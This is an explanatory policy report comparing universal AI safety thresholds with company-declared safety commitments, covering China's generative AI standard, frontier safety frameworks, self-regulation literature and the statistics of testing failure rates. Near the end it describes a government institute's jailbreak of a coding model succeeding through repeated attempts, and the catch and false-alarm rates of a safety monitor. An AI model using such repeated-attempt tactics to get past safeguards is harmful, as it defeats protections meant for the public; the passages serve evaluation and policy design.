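# Self-declared safety commitments as an alternative to universal safety thresholds for AI deployments

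## Universal thresholds and self-declared commitments

A universal safety threshold is a fixed requirement that an outside body, usually a government or a standards organisation, sets for every AI deployment it covers, so a homework helper and a hospital triage tool must meet the same standard. A self-declared safety commitment is a company's public statement of the safety standard it will meet and what it will do if it falls short. Customers, courts, regulators and the press can then hold the company to that statement.

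A developer trains an AI model, and a deployer puts a system into use or offers it to users. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT on its own models. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a model it rents from OpenAI is only a deployer. Most of the detailed public commitments come from developers that deploy their own models. These commitments only partly suit a deployer like the bank, which cannot retrain the model and has little reason to test whether it could help someone make bioweapons.

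A deployment's failure rate is the share of answers or tasks in which the system does something that the standard counts as unsafe. On its own the rate reveals little about damage. For that one needs the expected harm:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

A universal limit on failure rates can admit a deployment that does more harm than one it bars. In a hypothetical example, a recipe assistant gives a million answers a year, 1% of them are unsafe, and each unsafe answer costs somebody £1 on average. That makes 10,000 failures and £10,000 of harm. A drug-dosing assistant gives 10,000 answers a year, 0.1% of them are unsafe, and each unsafe answer costs £50,000 on average, which makes ten failures and £500,000 of harm. A universal limit of 0.5% would bar the recipe assistant and admit the dosing assistant, which does fifty times as much harm.

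### Four meanings of "threshold"

Writers on AI policy use the word "threshold" for at least four different things, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

One kind of universal threshold is a maximum risk, which caps the probability of harm itself. For example, under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance on the design of aircraft systems (advisory circular 25.1309-1), a catastrophic failure, which usually means losing the aeroplane and the people in it, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The number is the same for every manufacturer. Engineers can work towards it because they have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and computers fail, and can combine those figures into an estimate for the whole system.

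Nobody has comparable data on AI models helping people build weapons. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range of plausible values, when a regulator wants a single threshold.

Partly for that reason, AI companies mostly set their thresholds at dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could help someone do or could do by itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, quotes many such thresholds. In the version of OpenAI's rules quoted there, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI can still release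 a model that reaches that level, but it undertakes to wait until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Capability is an imperfect stand-in for risk, as Raman and colleagues concede, since the harm also depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face.

To check a system against a required pass rate, the deployer asks it a set number of questions and compares the share of acceptable answers with the required share. An ordinary business can do this without knowing how the developer built the model, but the usefulness of the result depends on the quality of the questions.

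Another kind of threshold, based on training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model), only determines whom a law covers. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). The developer of a model above that figure takes on more duties, but the model has not failed any test. A small model that gives terrible medical advice stays below the figure however much harm it does.

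### China's pass mark for generative AI services

China has a universal threshold for generative AI deployments. TC260, the committee that drafts its cybersecurity standards, released the first version in February 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China later issued a full national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the earlier pass marks for generated answers. Both documents address "service providers" (deployers, in the vocabulary above), meaning anyone who offers generative AI to the public through a chat window or a programming interface.

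The test starts from a list of 31 risks. Eight concern political and public-order content, such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and health. The last two, inaccuracy and uselessness, relate to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others.

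The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and people judge the answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The provider repeats the test with keyword searches and automatic classifiers, and the same 90% threshold applies.

The provider also runs two refusal tests, each on a sample of at least 300 questions. The system must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a bank it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled from a bank it should answer. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a provider cannot pass by having its system refuse every question that sounds sensitive.

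The question bank concentrates on the listed risks, while ordinary users mostly ask about other things, so a 90% pass mark does not mean that one everyday answer in ten may be unsafe. It is more awkward that every failure counts the same, so an answer that insults an occupation lowers the score as much as one that endangers somebody's health. In terms of the formula above, the standard sets a failure rate on a chosen set of questions and omits the number of uses and the average harm.

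A provider must add protection suited to the level of risk and the setting when its service supports critical infrastructure, public security, medical information, psychological counselling, financial information or a few similar uses. The clause that requires this gives no figure, so somebody still has to judge how much protection is enough for the uses where mistakes do the most harm, and the provider makes that judgement first.

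The catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes it as a recommended national standard, but it has practical weight because it supports the filing procedure for generative AI services. Under the 2024 document, a provider that files must submit a safety assessment, which it may carry out itself or hand to an outside agency. If the provider does the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legal aspects sign the report. A provider that misses a requirement can either show, with proof, that another measure achieves the same effect or explain how it plans to comply. A company building on another firm's foundation model had to choose one already on file with the regulator, which is one way to regulate deployers that don't train models themselves.

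In a note to its English translation of the standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the cutthroat competition and rapid turnover of models in China. An outside body set the pass mark, but the deployer can end up doing much of the checking.

### The search for a shared limit on severe risk

The Chinese test deals mainly with a system's output. Governments have also tried to agree on limits for rarer and much larger harms. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 27 nations committed to developing shared risk thresholds for the most advanced ("frontier") AI (UK government, 2024). They were to decide when a model's capabilities, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons, would pose severe risks without proper safeguards. They planned to have the thresholds ready for the next summit,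 in Paris in February 2025. In January 2025, the Future Society, a policy organisation, and its partners were still calling for concrete thresholds.

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a way to fill that gap. They define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety and human rights, and also include inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social values. The harm may come from deliberate misuse, a malfunction or a chain of failures. Their eight categories of risk range from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

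They propose that developers or governments set a threshold by comparing a model with a suitable base case to see how much risk it adds, then estimating how likely and how severe each outcome is. The threshold should leave a margin before the intolerable outcome, because the estimates may be wrong and the safeguards may fail. They also want many parties, not just developers, to deliberate over where to set it. They would accept "good, not perfect" thresholds now rather than wait for better data.

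They also criticise the capability thresholds that companies favour, because a company that looks only for catastrophic misuse can miss the slow, cumulative damage of ordinary systems in important places, such as large-scale discrimination. The criticism is fair, but including such harms makes a universal limit harder to write. A probability per flight hour works because it measures one kind of event, a crash. Job losses, biased decisions and a chemical attack have no common unit, and the authors offer a template for drawing red lines rather than a finished set of them. They also write mainly for model developers and their regulators, so a hospital choosing a chatbot would not find its limit there.

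### Standards that companies write for themselves

Companies had begun to set their own limits before that summit. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The latest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* is 3.4. In such a document, generally called a safety framework, a company typically names the capabilities it considers dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and commits to particular safeguards if a model has them. Many frameworks also commit the company not to deploy a model, or not to continue developing it, if the safeguards are not ready.

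At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies turned this practice into a joint promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), bringing the total to twenty.

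*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced by AGORA) commits each signatory to publish a framework stating when a severe risk would become intolerable unless mitigated. Each company chooses this threshold and may define it by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, provided that someone can assess whether a model has crossed it. The company must explain how it chose the threshold and give examples, and it should take input from trusted parties, including its home government "as appropriate". If it cannot keep a risk below the threshold, it undertakes not to develop or deploy the system. It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, and it may change its approach if it publishes the reasons.

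With that much latitude, companies set different thresholds for the same danger. In the biological-weapons passages that METR quoted in December 2025, G42 of Abu Dhabi referred to a person with only introductory biology. Microsoft's "High" level covered meaningful help to someone with a general science education in developing a known weapon, or to a PhD-level expert in developing a new one. Google DeepMind came closer to a risk threshold by asking whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a baseline without generative AI. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, concentrated on risks such as malware, insecure code and unlawful discrimination. Cohere's list is probably the most useful of the four for the bank with its customer-service assistant.

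METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists twelve companies with published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the same number, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. All twelve companies on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments, ten at the summit and the other two, Nvidia and Magic, in February 2025. Of the eight other signatories, six had published no framework when METR compiled the index. The remaining two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had a framework for AI that runs on devices.

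The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded a different and smaller group of nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, had none. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) also had none, and the institute told Mistral to publish one. Z.ai and Mistral had both promised a framework by February 2025, so they were about sixteen months late.

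A safety commitment is self-declared if the company bound by it also wrote it, whether or not the law enforces it. The Seoul promise is voluntary, as is most AI risk management according to Bengio and colleagues. But California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, and Anthropic has published one to meet that duty. A government standard can also be voluntary, as with GB/T 45654-2025, which Chinese officials wrote and issued as a recommendation.

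## The argument for letting deployers set their own standard

The idea that companies should write their own safety rules and be held accountable for breaking them is much older than the AI industry's frameworks. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposed it as a way to control corporate crime. A government would require each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency would let citizens' groups comment on the rules, then approve them or send them back as too weak. The company would pay for its own inspectors, and it would be a crime for their director not to tell the agency when managers overruled the inspectors. Breaking the approved rules would also be an offence.

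That is much stricter than most AI commitments, which no agency approves. But Braithwaite, a criminologist, gave much the same reasons for tailored rules that people now give for AI. A deployer knows its own use and users better than a regulator does. Uses differ in how much safety they need. A test written into law goes out of date before legislators can replace it. If companies set different standards, others can see which ones work, and outsiders can measure each company against the standard it has stated. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

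### Deployers know their own use and users

Food regulators faced this problem decades ago. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines US programmes that made companies plan for their own hazards. Under the food programme, Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a company works out where contamination could enter its process, sets a limit at each critical point and records whether it stays within the limits. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this approach to fruit juice, it noted that no two processors had the same suppliers, techniques and buildings, even when they made comparable products, and chatbots surely vary more than juice does.

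Companies can also inspect themselves more thoroughly than governments do. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company that Braithwaite visited, three head-office inspectors arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government's health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. A quality manager at another company slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether his staff would report them, which government inspectors had no legal power to do.

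With AI, though, the relevant knowledge is split between the developer and the deployer. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that developers often don't know how people will use a system. Deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer didn't foresee, and the developer may not disclose how it measured risk. The bank with the customer-service assistant, for example, knows what a wrong answer about an overdraft costs its customers, but it may not know how often the model invents a fee. It can find out by asking the assistant a few thousand questions, although this won't reveal much about very rare failures.

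A larger difficulty is that knowing about a hazard does not give a company a reason to pay for fixing it. Braithwaite himself called this the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation, because companies may be better able than governments to control their own conduct but no more willing to do so. Coglianese and Lazer add that a company has little motive to reveal what it knows, and that the hazards only an insider would spot are often the easiest to hide.

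The early results from HACCP were poor on this point. In 2000–01 the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 of those, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete, so the company had not written down knowledge that the programme relies on. The 47 plants were slightly under 1% of those the department inspects, and the rate may not hold for the rest.

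Requiring a company to look for improvements is sometimes enough to get it to make them. Massachusetts required companies that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but left them free to ignore the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Coglianese and Lazer attribute this to changes that pay for themselves but that a company won't search for unprompted. They think companies more often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to act on the plan. A shop that tests its chatbot will probably correct wrong answers about refunds, because those cost it money, but it has much less reason to correct an answer that hurts a stranger.

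Braithwaite hoped that companies would feel more bound by rules they had written. An Australian executive at an international drug company had told him that if staff fudged a research result, it was the Health Department's job to catch it. A company that writes its own rules finds that excuse harder to use, although Braithwaite conceded that its commitment would weaken if the agency rejected the company's first draft and imposed different rules.

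Braithwaite thought that companies below a certain size couldn't support an independent compliance unit, and he would have let small companies choose a ready-made set of rules or copy another company's from a public register. A dental practice with a booking chatbot, for example, would be using a standard that someone else had written.

### The right level of safety differs between uses

NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. NIST argues that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. It says organisations should follow existing rules and guidelines for their sector and, where there are none, define a reasonable tolerance themselves. *Appendix D* lists avoiding "one-size-fits-all requirements" among the framework's intended attributes.

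This is respectable support for the premise, but it has limits. NIST wrote the framework for voluntary use, so its refusal to set a number does not show that a compulsory number would fail. NIST also tells organisations to stop developing and deploying a system when the risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring. And one reason NIST gives for why risk tolerance varies is that organisations have different priorities and resources. That may explain why a hospital short of money accepts more errors, but it does not reduce the harm to a patient who gets the wrong dose.

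Braithwaite also argues, following the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, that a stricter uniform rule can make the public less safe. A company compares the cost of complying with the expected cost of getting caught. As the government tightens the standard, the cost of complying rises steeply while the expected penalty barely changes. The companies that still comply perform better, but more and more companies break the rule and risk the penalty. Past some point, which differs between kinds of company, overall performance falls. A set of unequal standards might therefore protect the public better than any single one. However, the argument depends on weak enforcement, which is at least as much of a problem for a standard that a company sets for itself.

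Someone other than the deployer can set different safety thresholds for different uses. Braithwaite points out that water-pollution permits in the United States vary enormously with the location and age of the plant and the economic health of the industry. The government sets those limits, and a person who wilfully breaks one can go to prison. Differences between uses are a good reason to reject a single universal threshold, but they support letting deployers set their own only if deployers would choose better than an outsider. That depends on what deployers know and what they have reason to do.

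Braithwaite thought some limits should be uniform. He thought the maximum amount of dust in a coal mine should be the same nationwide, and that a mine unable to meet it should close, because he feared cosy deals between mine owners and local officials.

Coglianese and Lazer offer a rough rule for choosing among types of regulation. A regulator can require a particular technology if companies are alike and their methods are stable, and it can set a limit on the outcome if it can measure that outcome easily. The case for making companies write and follow their own plans is strongest when neither condition holds.

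AI deployments are varied and change quickly, so requiring a particular technology looks like a bad idea for most of them. A common limit on outcomes is at least practical for harms that can be measured, such as a chatbot's bad answers, which anyone can count by asking it a thousand questions, as Chinese providers must. But there is no way to count the attacks that a model might one day help someone commit. The case for letting deployers set their own standards is therefore strongest for the harms that are hardest to measure. Unfortunately, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, the same conditions make it hard for a government to tell whether a company's plan is any good.

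### Tests age faster than laws

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating companies instead of models, partly because legal thresholds for advanced models quickly become outdated. A law aimed at today's most advanced models will soon cover ordinary ones, including those of small companies that may be unable to comply. Many thresholds also predate "reasoning" models, which developers improve through extensive trial-and-error training after the initial training run, and would not have covered them even though they were plainly among the most advanced. Developers also update their models almost weekly, so it's unclear which version a law should apply to.

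Most of this argument concerns thresholds that determine whom a law covers, such as those based on training compute. It is less persuasive about safety standards that a system must meet. A limit on how often a medical assistant recommends the wrong dose doesn't become obsolete when a better model comes out, and if anything becomes easier to meet.

Ball has extended the argument to California's Senate Bill 53, which leaves most of the substance of a safety framework to the company that writes it. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, reports his view that this flexibility is arguably a strength, since the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and technologists should take the lead. The Midas Project tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher thinks Ball is probably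 right that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards, but she objects to companies writing the standards that bind them. They disagree less about how slow legislatures are than about who should write the standards instead. Ball's own 2025 proposal didn't leave this to companies alone, since private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that opted in.

Public rules change slowly partly because exceptions set precedents. Suppose a drug company wants to replace an old quality test with a better one. Braithwaite explains that under a general rule, the agency has to worry that every other company will demand to drop the test too, or that defendants in pending cases will cite the exception. If each company has its own rules, the agency can approve the change without those worries. Willing companies can also tighten their rules as soon as a new hazard appears, while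 the agency argues with the others.

The same freedom allows a company to loosen its standard just as quickly. An agency can prevent that by requiring approval for every change, but this brings back some of the delay. Officials in the Department of Agriculture's two largest inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the food-safety plans in their areas, and Coglianese and Lazer feared that plants would either stick with old plans or run new ones unreviewed for years. Mine-safety officials, by contrast, told Braithwaite that they could review most company plans for roof support, dust control and ventilation in a couple of person-days, though an innovative plan might take thirty. The length of the delay seems to depend on how many suitable staff the agency has and how routine the plans are.

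A law can also set the pass mark while letting the test questions change, as China does by having providers update their questions every month. So the speed of AI development is a strong reason to keep particular test questions out of legislation, but a weaker reason to let deployers decide how many wrong answers are acceptable.

### Different standards can show what works

If every company has to use the same method, nobody finds out whether another method would have been better. Executives at leading drug companies complained to Braithwaite that FDA rules had at times forced them to adopt second-best techniques. He expected that companies given more freedom would invent cheaper and more effective controls. Some inventions would be worse than what they replaced, and he relied on watchful regulators and compensation for victims to limit the damage. Ball similarly wants different ways of governing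 AI to compete.

Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* compares AI with early aviation, where airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices through industry associations and the government later built formal rules on them. Voluntary adoption lets a government see whether a practice is workable before making it compulsory.

But variety alone doesn't produce much evidence. Braithwaite cites a US presidential commission that compared injuries in underground coal mines. For every 200,000 hours worked, Westmoreland Coal had 21 injuries that led to a lost day of work, while United States Steel had three. Because both companies were counting the same thing, a regulator could compare the two rates and reasonably ask what United States Steel was doing differently. AI companies' thresholds for biological weapons share no such measure, so if two companies each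 report that they stayed within their own limits, a regulator can't tell from those reports which is safer.

Even with a common measure, it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. After HACCP took effect, the share of meat and poultry samples containing *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. Massachusetts reported that companies' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999 and that toxic emissions fell by 87%. But many other New England states also cut emissions by more than the national average, without comparable programmes. Massachusetts also kept the companies' plans confidential, so companies couldn't copy good ideas from each other's plans.

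Learning from experiments also requires surviving the failed ones. Wildeford cites the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, whose 1911 collapse killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. He doubts that society can learn this way from an AI catastrophe that harms billions of people at once. Customer-service assistants are much better suited to experiment, since their mistakes are usually small and a deployer can collect many of them quickly. The argument from experiment is weak for catastrophic misuse, except where companies can compare their safeguards in tests without waiting for a disaster.

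### A stated standard gives outsiders something to measure

Braithwaite's main worked example was accounting. Most countries prosecuted companies that failed to report "true and fair" accounts or to follow accepted accounting standards. Every accountant had a different idea of what those phrases meant, so an accused company could easily find an eminent expert to approve whatever it had done. Yet one detailed set of rules would not suit both a backyard business and a multinational bank. Braithwaite proposed that each company write its own accounting rules, have an agency approve them, and show them to investors. A prosecutor would then only have to prove that the company had broken them.

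An AI company's safety claim can be checked only if it is specific. Nobody can prove a company wrong when it says it takes safety seriously. But if it says its assistant recommends a wrong dose in fewer than one answer in 10,000, someone with access to the assistant and a good set of questions can check. Of the argument's premises, this one requires the least trust in the company's motives, because a company may state a clear standard for purely commercial reasons and still give critics a standard to hold it to.

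Letting deployers set their own standard depends on outsiders being able to see what happens. FDA inspectors visited fish processors once a year and usually examined a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so they reviewed the paperwork. NIST also warns that people can oversimplify or game measures of AI risk, and a deployer that sets both the test and the pass mark has an obvious temptation to do so.

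A company can also fully meet a weak standard. Gallagher uses accounting to make this objection and reaches the opposite conclusion from Braithwaite. She argues that no one thinks a public company should write the accounting rules it is audited against. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit body, writes those rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board.

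"No one" is too strong, since Braithwaite proposed letting companies write their own rules. But he required an agency to approve each company's rules, and he wanted the resulting accounts to be acceptably comparable with those of other companies. The second condition supports much of Gallagher's argument, because investors read accounts partly to choose between companies, and thousands of private rulebooks would make that very difficult. A company also gains from an accounting rule that makes its profits look better, much as a deployer gains from a test it knows it can pass. Gallagher's comparison is a sound objection to letting each deployer invent its own way of measuring safety.

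The need to compare deployers' safety is a fairly weak objection to letting them choose how safe to be. Accounting rules govern how a company counts its debts, but most companies may borrow as much as lenders will give them. Similarly, AI deployers could share a method for measuring failures while each states the rate it will accept. This wouldn't satisfy somebody who expects deployers to accept too many failures, which is a reasonable worry when the harm falls on outsiders. An investor who dislikes a company's debts can sell the shares, but a bystander can't avoid the effects of a chatbot's mistakes in the same way. Banks, whose collapse can hurt people who never dealt with them, do face legal limits on how much they can borrow relative to their capital.

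Tailored standards also make overall compliance harder to track. The US government's audit office found that food inspectors didn't consistently record repeat violations, partly because the Department of Agriculture had no uniform criteria for identifying them. Coglianese and Lazer suggest this may have been a consequence of the approach itself, since violations are specific to each plant when plants write their own plans.

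### A small model of the choice

Much of the argument depends on how much uses differ and how much of the harm the deployer bears. The illustrative model below, made for this report, combines these two factors using invented numbers.

Give each use of an AI system a harm weight h, meaning the amount of harm that one more unit of safety prevents. A recipe assistant would have a low h and a drug-dosing assistant a high one. A safety level s brings a benefit of hs and costs cs²/2, where c is a constant that sets how expensive safety is. Because of the square, each further unit of safety costs more than the one before. The net benefit is:

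hs − cs²/2

Society's net benefit is largest when s = h/c, the level at which a little more safety would cost as much as the harm it prevents. At any other level, society is worse off by (c/2)(s − h/c)², so doubling the distance from the best level in either direction quadruples the loss.

Suppose a government must pick one level for every use. The best it can do is the mean of h divided by c, and the average loss is then:

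Var(h)/2c

Var(h) is the variance of h, the average squared distance between each harm weight and the mean. If all uses are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and a uniform rule is perfect.

Now let each deployer choose. It pays the full cost of safety but only a fraction t of the harm, through liability, lost customers or otherwise. This fraction is its internalised share. The deployer compares a benefit of ths with a cost of cs²/2, so it chooses th/c. That is too low whenever t is less than 1, and the average loss is:

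(1 − t)² × mean of h² / 2c

Take three uses with harm weights of 1, 1 and 10. Their mean is 4, their variance is 18 and the mean of their squares is 34. The uniform rule loses 9/c and self-set standards lose 17(1 − t)²/c. The two are equal when (1 − t)² = 9/17, which makes t about 0.27. With c set to 1, the results look like this:

| Rule | Level for each low-harm use | Level for the high-harm use | Loss on each low-harm use | Loss on the high-harm use | Average loss |
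|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 18 | 9 |
| Self-set, t = 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.32 | 32 | 10.88 |
| Self-set, t = 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.25 | 24.5 | 8.33 |
| Self-set, t = 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.13 | 12.5 | 4.25 |

Deployers only need to bear a little over a quarter of the harm they cause (the share t) for self-set standards to do better than the uniform rule here. The uniform rule does badly because it requires four times as much safety as the two low-harm uses need and less than half of what the dangerous one needs. If the uses were more alike, with weights of 1, 1 and 2, self-set standards would do better only if t were above two thirds.

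When t = 0.3, self-set standards have a lower average loss than the uniform rule, but they give the dangerous use a safety level of 3 instead of 4. All of the improvement comes from the low-harm uses, which save money on precautions they didn't need. The people exposed to the dangerous use are worse off, and self-set standards protect them better than the uniform rule only when t exceeds 0.4. Averaging the losses treats a pound saved by a deployer as equal to a pound's worth of harm to somebody else, and many people would reject that trade.

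Some of the other assumptions favour the government, such as that it knows the average harm weight exactly and that every deployer obeys its rule. Others favour self-set standards, such as that each deployer knows its own harm weight, keeps to the level that suits its interests and costs nothing to check. The model also assumes that the government can't set two levels. If it could, and the government could reliably tell the dangerous use from the others, it could set levels of 1 and 10 and lose nothing.

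The most important assumption is that t, the share of the harm a deployer pays for, is the same for every use. A shop may pay for most of its chatbot's mistakes through refunds and lost customers, while a company whose system helps somebody commit a serious crime may pay for almost none of the damage. If the share is smallest where the harm is greatest, self-set standards can do worse than the uniform rule even when the average share is well above 0.27.

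## How to write a commitment that outsiders can check

A self-set standard is worth little if nobody can tell whether the deployer keeps it. Suppose the bank with the customer-service assistant promises that it "gives customers accurate and reliable information". The bank hasn't said how accurate the assistant will be, on which subjects, or who will measure it. A checkable version of the same promise has nine parts:

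| Part | The bank's new wording |
|---|---|
| System and version | The assistant in our app, from version 4.2 onwards, including its model, instructions and source documents. We number every change. |
| Uses | Questions from personal customers about fees, interest rates and deadlines. |
| Failure | An answer that contradicts our published price list on that day. |
| Limit | At most 1 failure in 1,000 answers, with refusals of at most 5%. |
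| Test and sample | Each quarter, a random sample of 10,000 of that quarter's questions and the assistant's replies. Sixteen or more failures are a breach. |
| Judge | Two reviewers from an outside firm, working separately. A third settles disagreements. |
| Breach | We switch off answers on these subjects, publish the result and refund customers who lost money. |
| Deadline | We publish results within 30 days of the quarter's end and switch off the answers within 24 hours of finding a breach. |
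| Changes | We publish every change, with reasons, 60 days before it takes effect. |

The commitment includes a version number because a test result describes only the system tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes 3,526 hours of red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system's safeguards. The red-teamers tested the safeguards around earlier models, and OpenAI adjusted the main safeguard a few times during the testing. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results much. That may be right, but an outsider has to take OpenAI's word for it. The bank has an extra problem because its supplier can update the model even if the bank changes nothing.

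Defining a failure is hard, partly because of refusals. The bank needs a limit on them, as the Chinese standard has, or its assistant could pass by refusing everything. Refusals can also distort tests of dangerous knowledge. On one biology test, an earlier OpenAI model refused or held back on 30% of the questions, which made it look less capable than it was. OpenAI counts such answers as correct when it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level, so that refusals don't hide the model's capabilities.

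The definition also needs the right unit. A wrong fee harms the customer who receives it, so the bank can count answers. Somebody trying to misuse a model can keep trying. In about ten hours the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round safeguards) for GPT-5.3-Codex. With up to 200 tries at each request, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 0.75% would be enough to produce that result:

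1 − (1 − 0.0075)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

A company could truthfully claim that its safeguards stop 99% of attempts even if an attacker who keeps trying usually gets through. A commitment about misuse should therefore state how many attempts by the same attacker it covers.

The choice of judge can change the result as well. OpenAI's automated monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex caught 88.8% of the risky answers in a deliberately difficult test, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers, which makes sense when the goal is to catch them. But such a monitor would be close to useless for judging whether a rare failure happens once or twice in 1,000 answers, because false alarms could far outnumber the real failures. People disagree too. Red-teamers sent OpenAI 279 reports of content they said the monitor should have blocked, and OpenAI counted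 only the 132 that two expert reviewers agreed on.

Companies' frameworks contain some good models for the remaining parts. Naver, a South Korean company, undertakes to test its models every three months or whenever their performance has increased sixfold, so anyone can tell when a test is late. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for changing its commitments. The company may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. An outsider can easily check the announcement, but OpenAI itself judges the overall risk.

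### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the company behind the drug-dosing assistant promises a wrong dose in at most 1 answer in 10,000. If the true failure rate is p and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is:

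p ≈ 3/n

The company would therefore need about 30,000 answers with no wrong doses to support its promise. If it checks only 1,000 answers and finds no wrong doses, that shows only that the error rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. The total needed rises to about 47,000 answers if one has a wrong dose, and to about 63,000 if two do.

Requiring 30,000 answers without a failure is a demanding test even for an honest company. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 answers on average, as promised, would pass only 5% of the time. One ten times safer would still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

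The bank's wording instead counts the promise as kept unless there are too many failures to blame on bad luck. Suppose a tester finds 18 failures in 10,000 answers. The declared rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce ten on average, and the chance of 18 or more would be about 1.4%. That is strong evidence against the bank, though it doesn't mean there is a 1.4% chance that the bank kept its promise. If twenty groups ran the same test on an assistant that failed at exactly the declared rate, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one group found 18 or more failures. A journalist who reported only that group's result would mislead readers.

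So the bank should say in advance which test counts and how many failures make a breach. With a trigger of 16 failures in 10,000 answers, an assistant exactly at the limit would breach by bad luck slightly less than 5% of the time, or about once in five years of quarterly tests. If the assistant failed twice as often as promised, each test would have about an 84% chance of catching it. With a sample of only 1,000 answers, the bank would have to set the trigger at four failures to keep false alarms below 5%, and each test would then catch the same assistant only about 14% of the time. China's providers can use 1,000 questions because their standard allows up to 10% of the answers to fail.

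Giving the bank the benefit of the doubt seems fair when the harm is a wrong fee that it can refund. For drug doses, the company should probably have to produce the clean run. Either approach is expensive, because two reviewers who each spend two minutes per answer need about 670 hours in total to judge 10,000 answers. A bank can afford that every quarter, but a dental practice can't.

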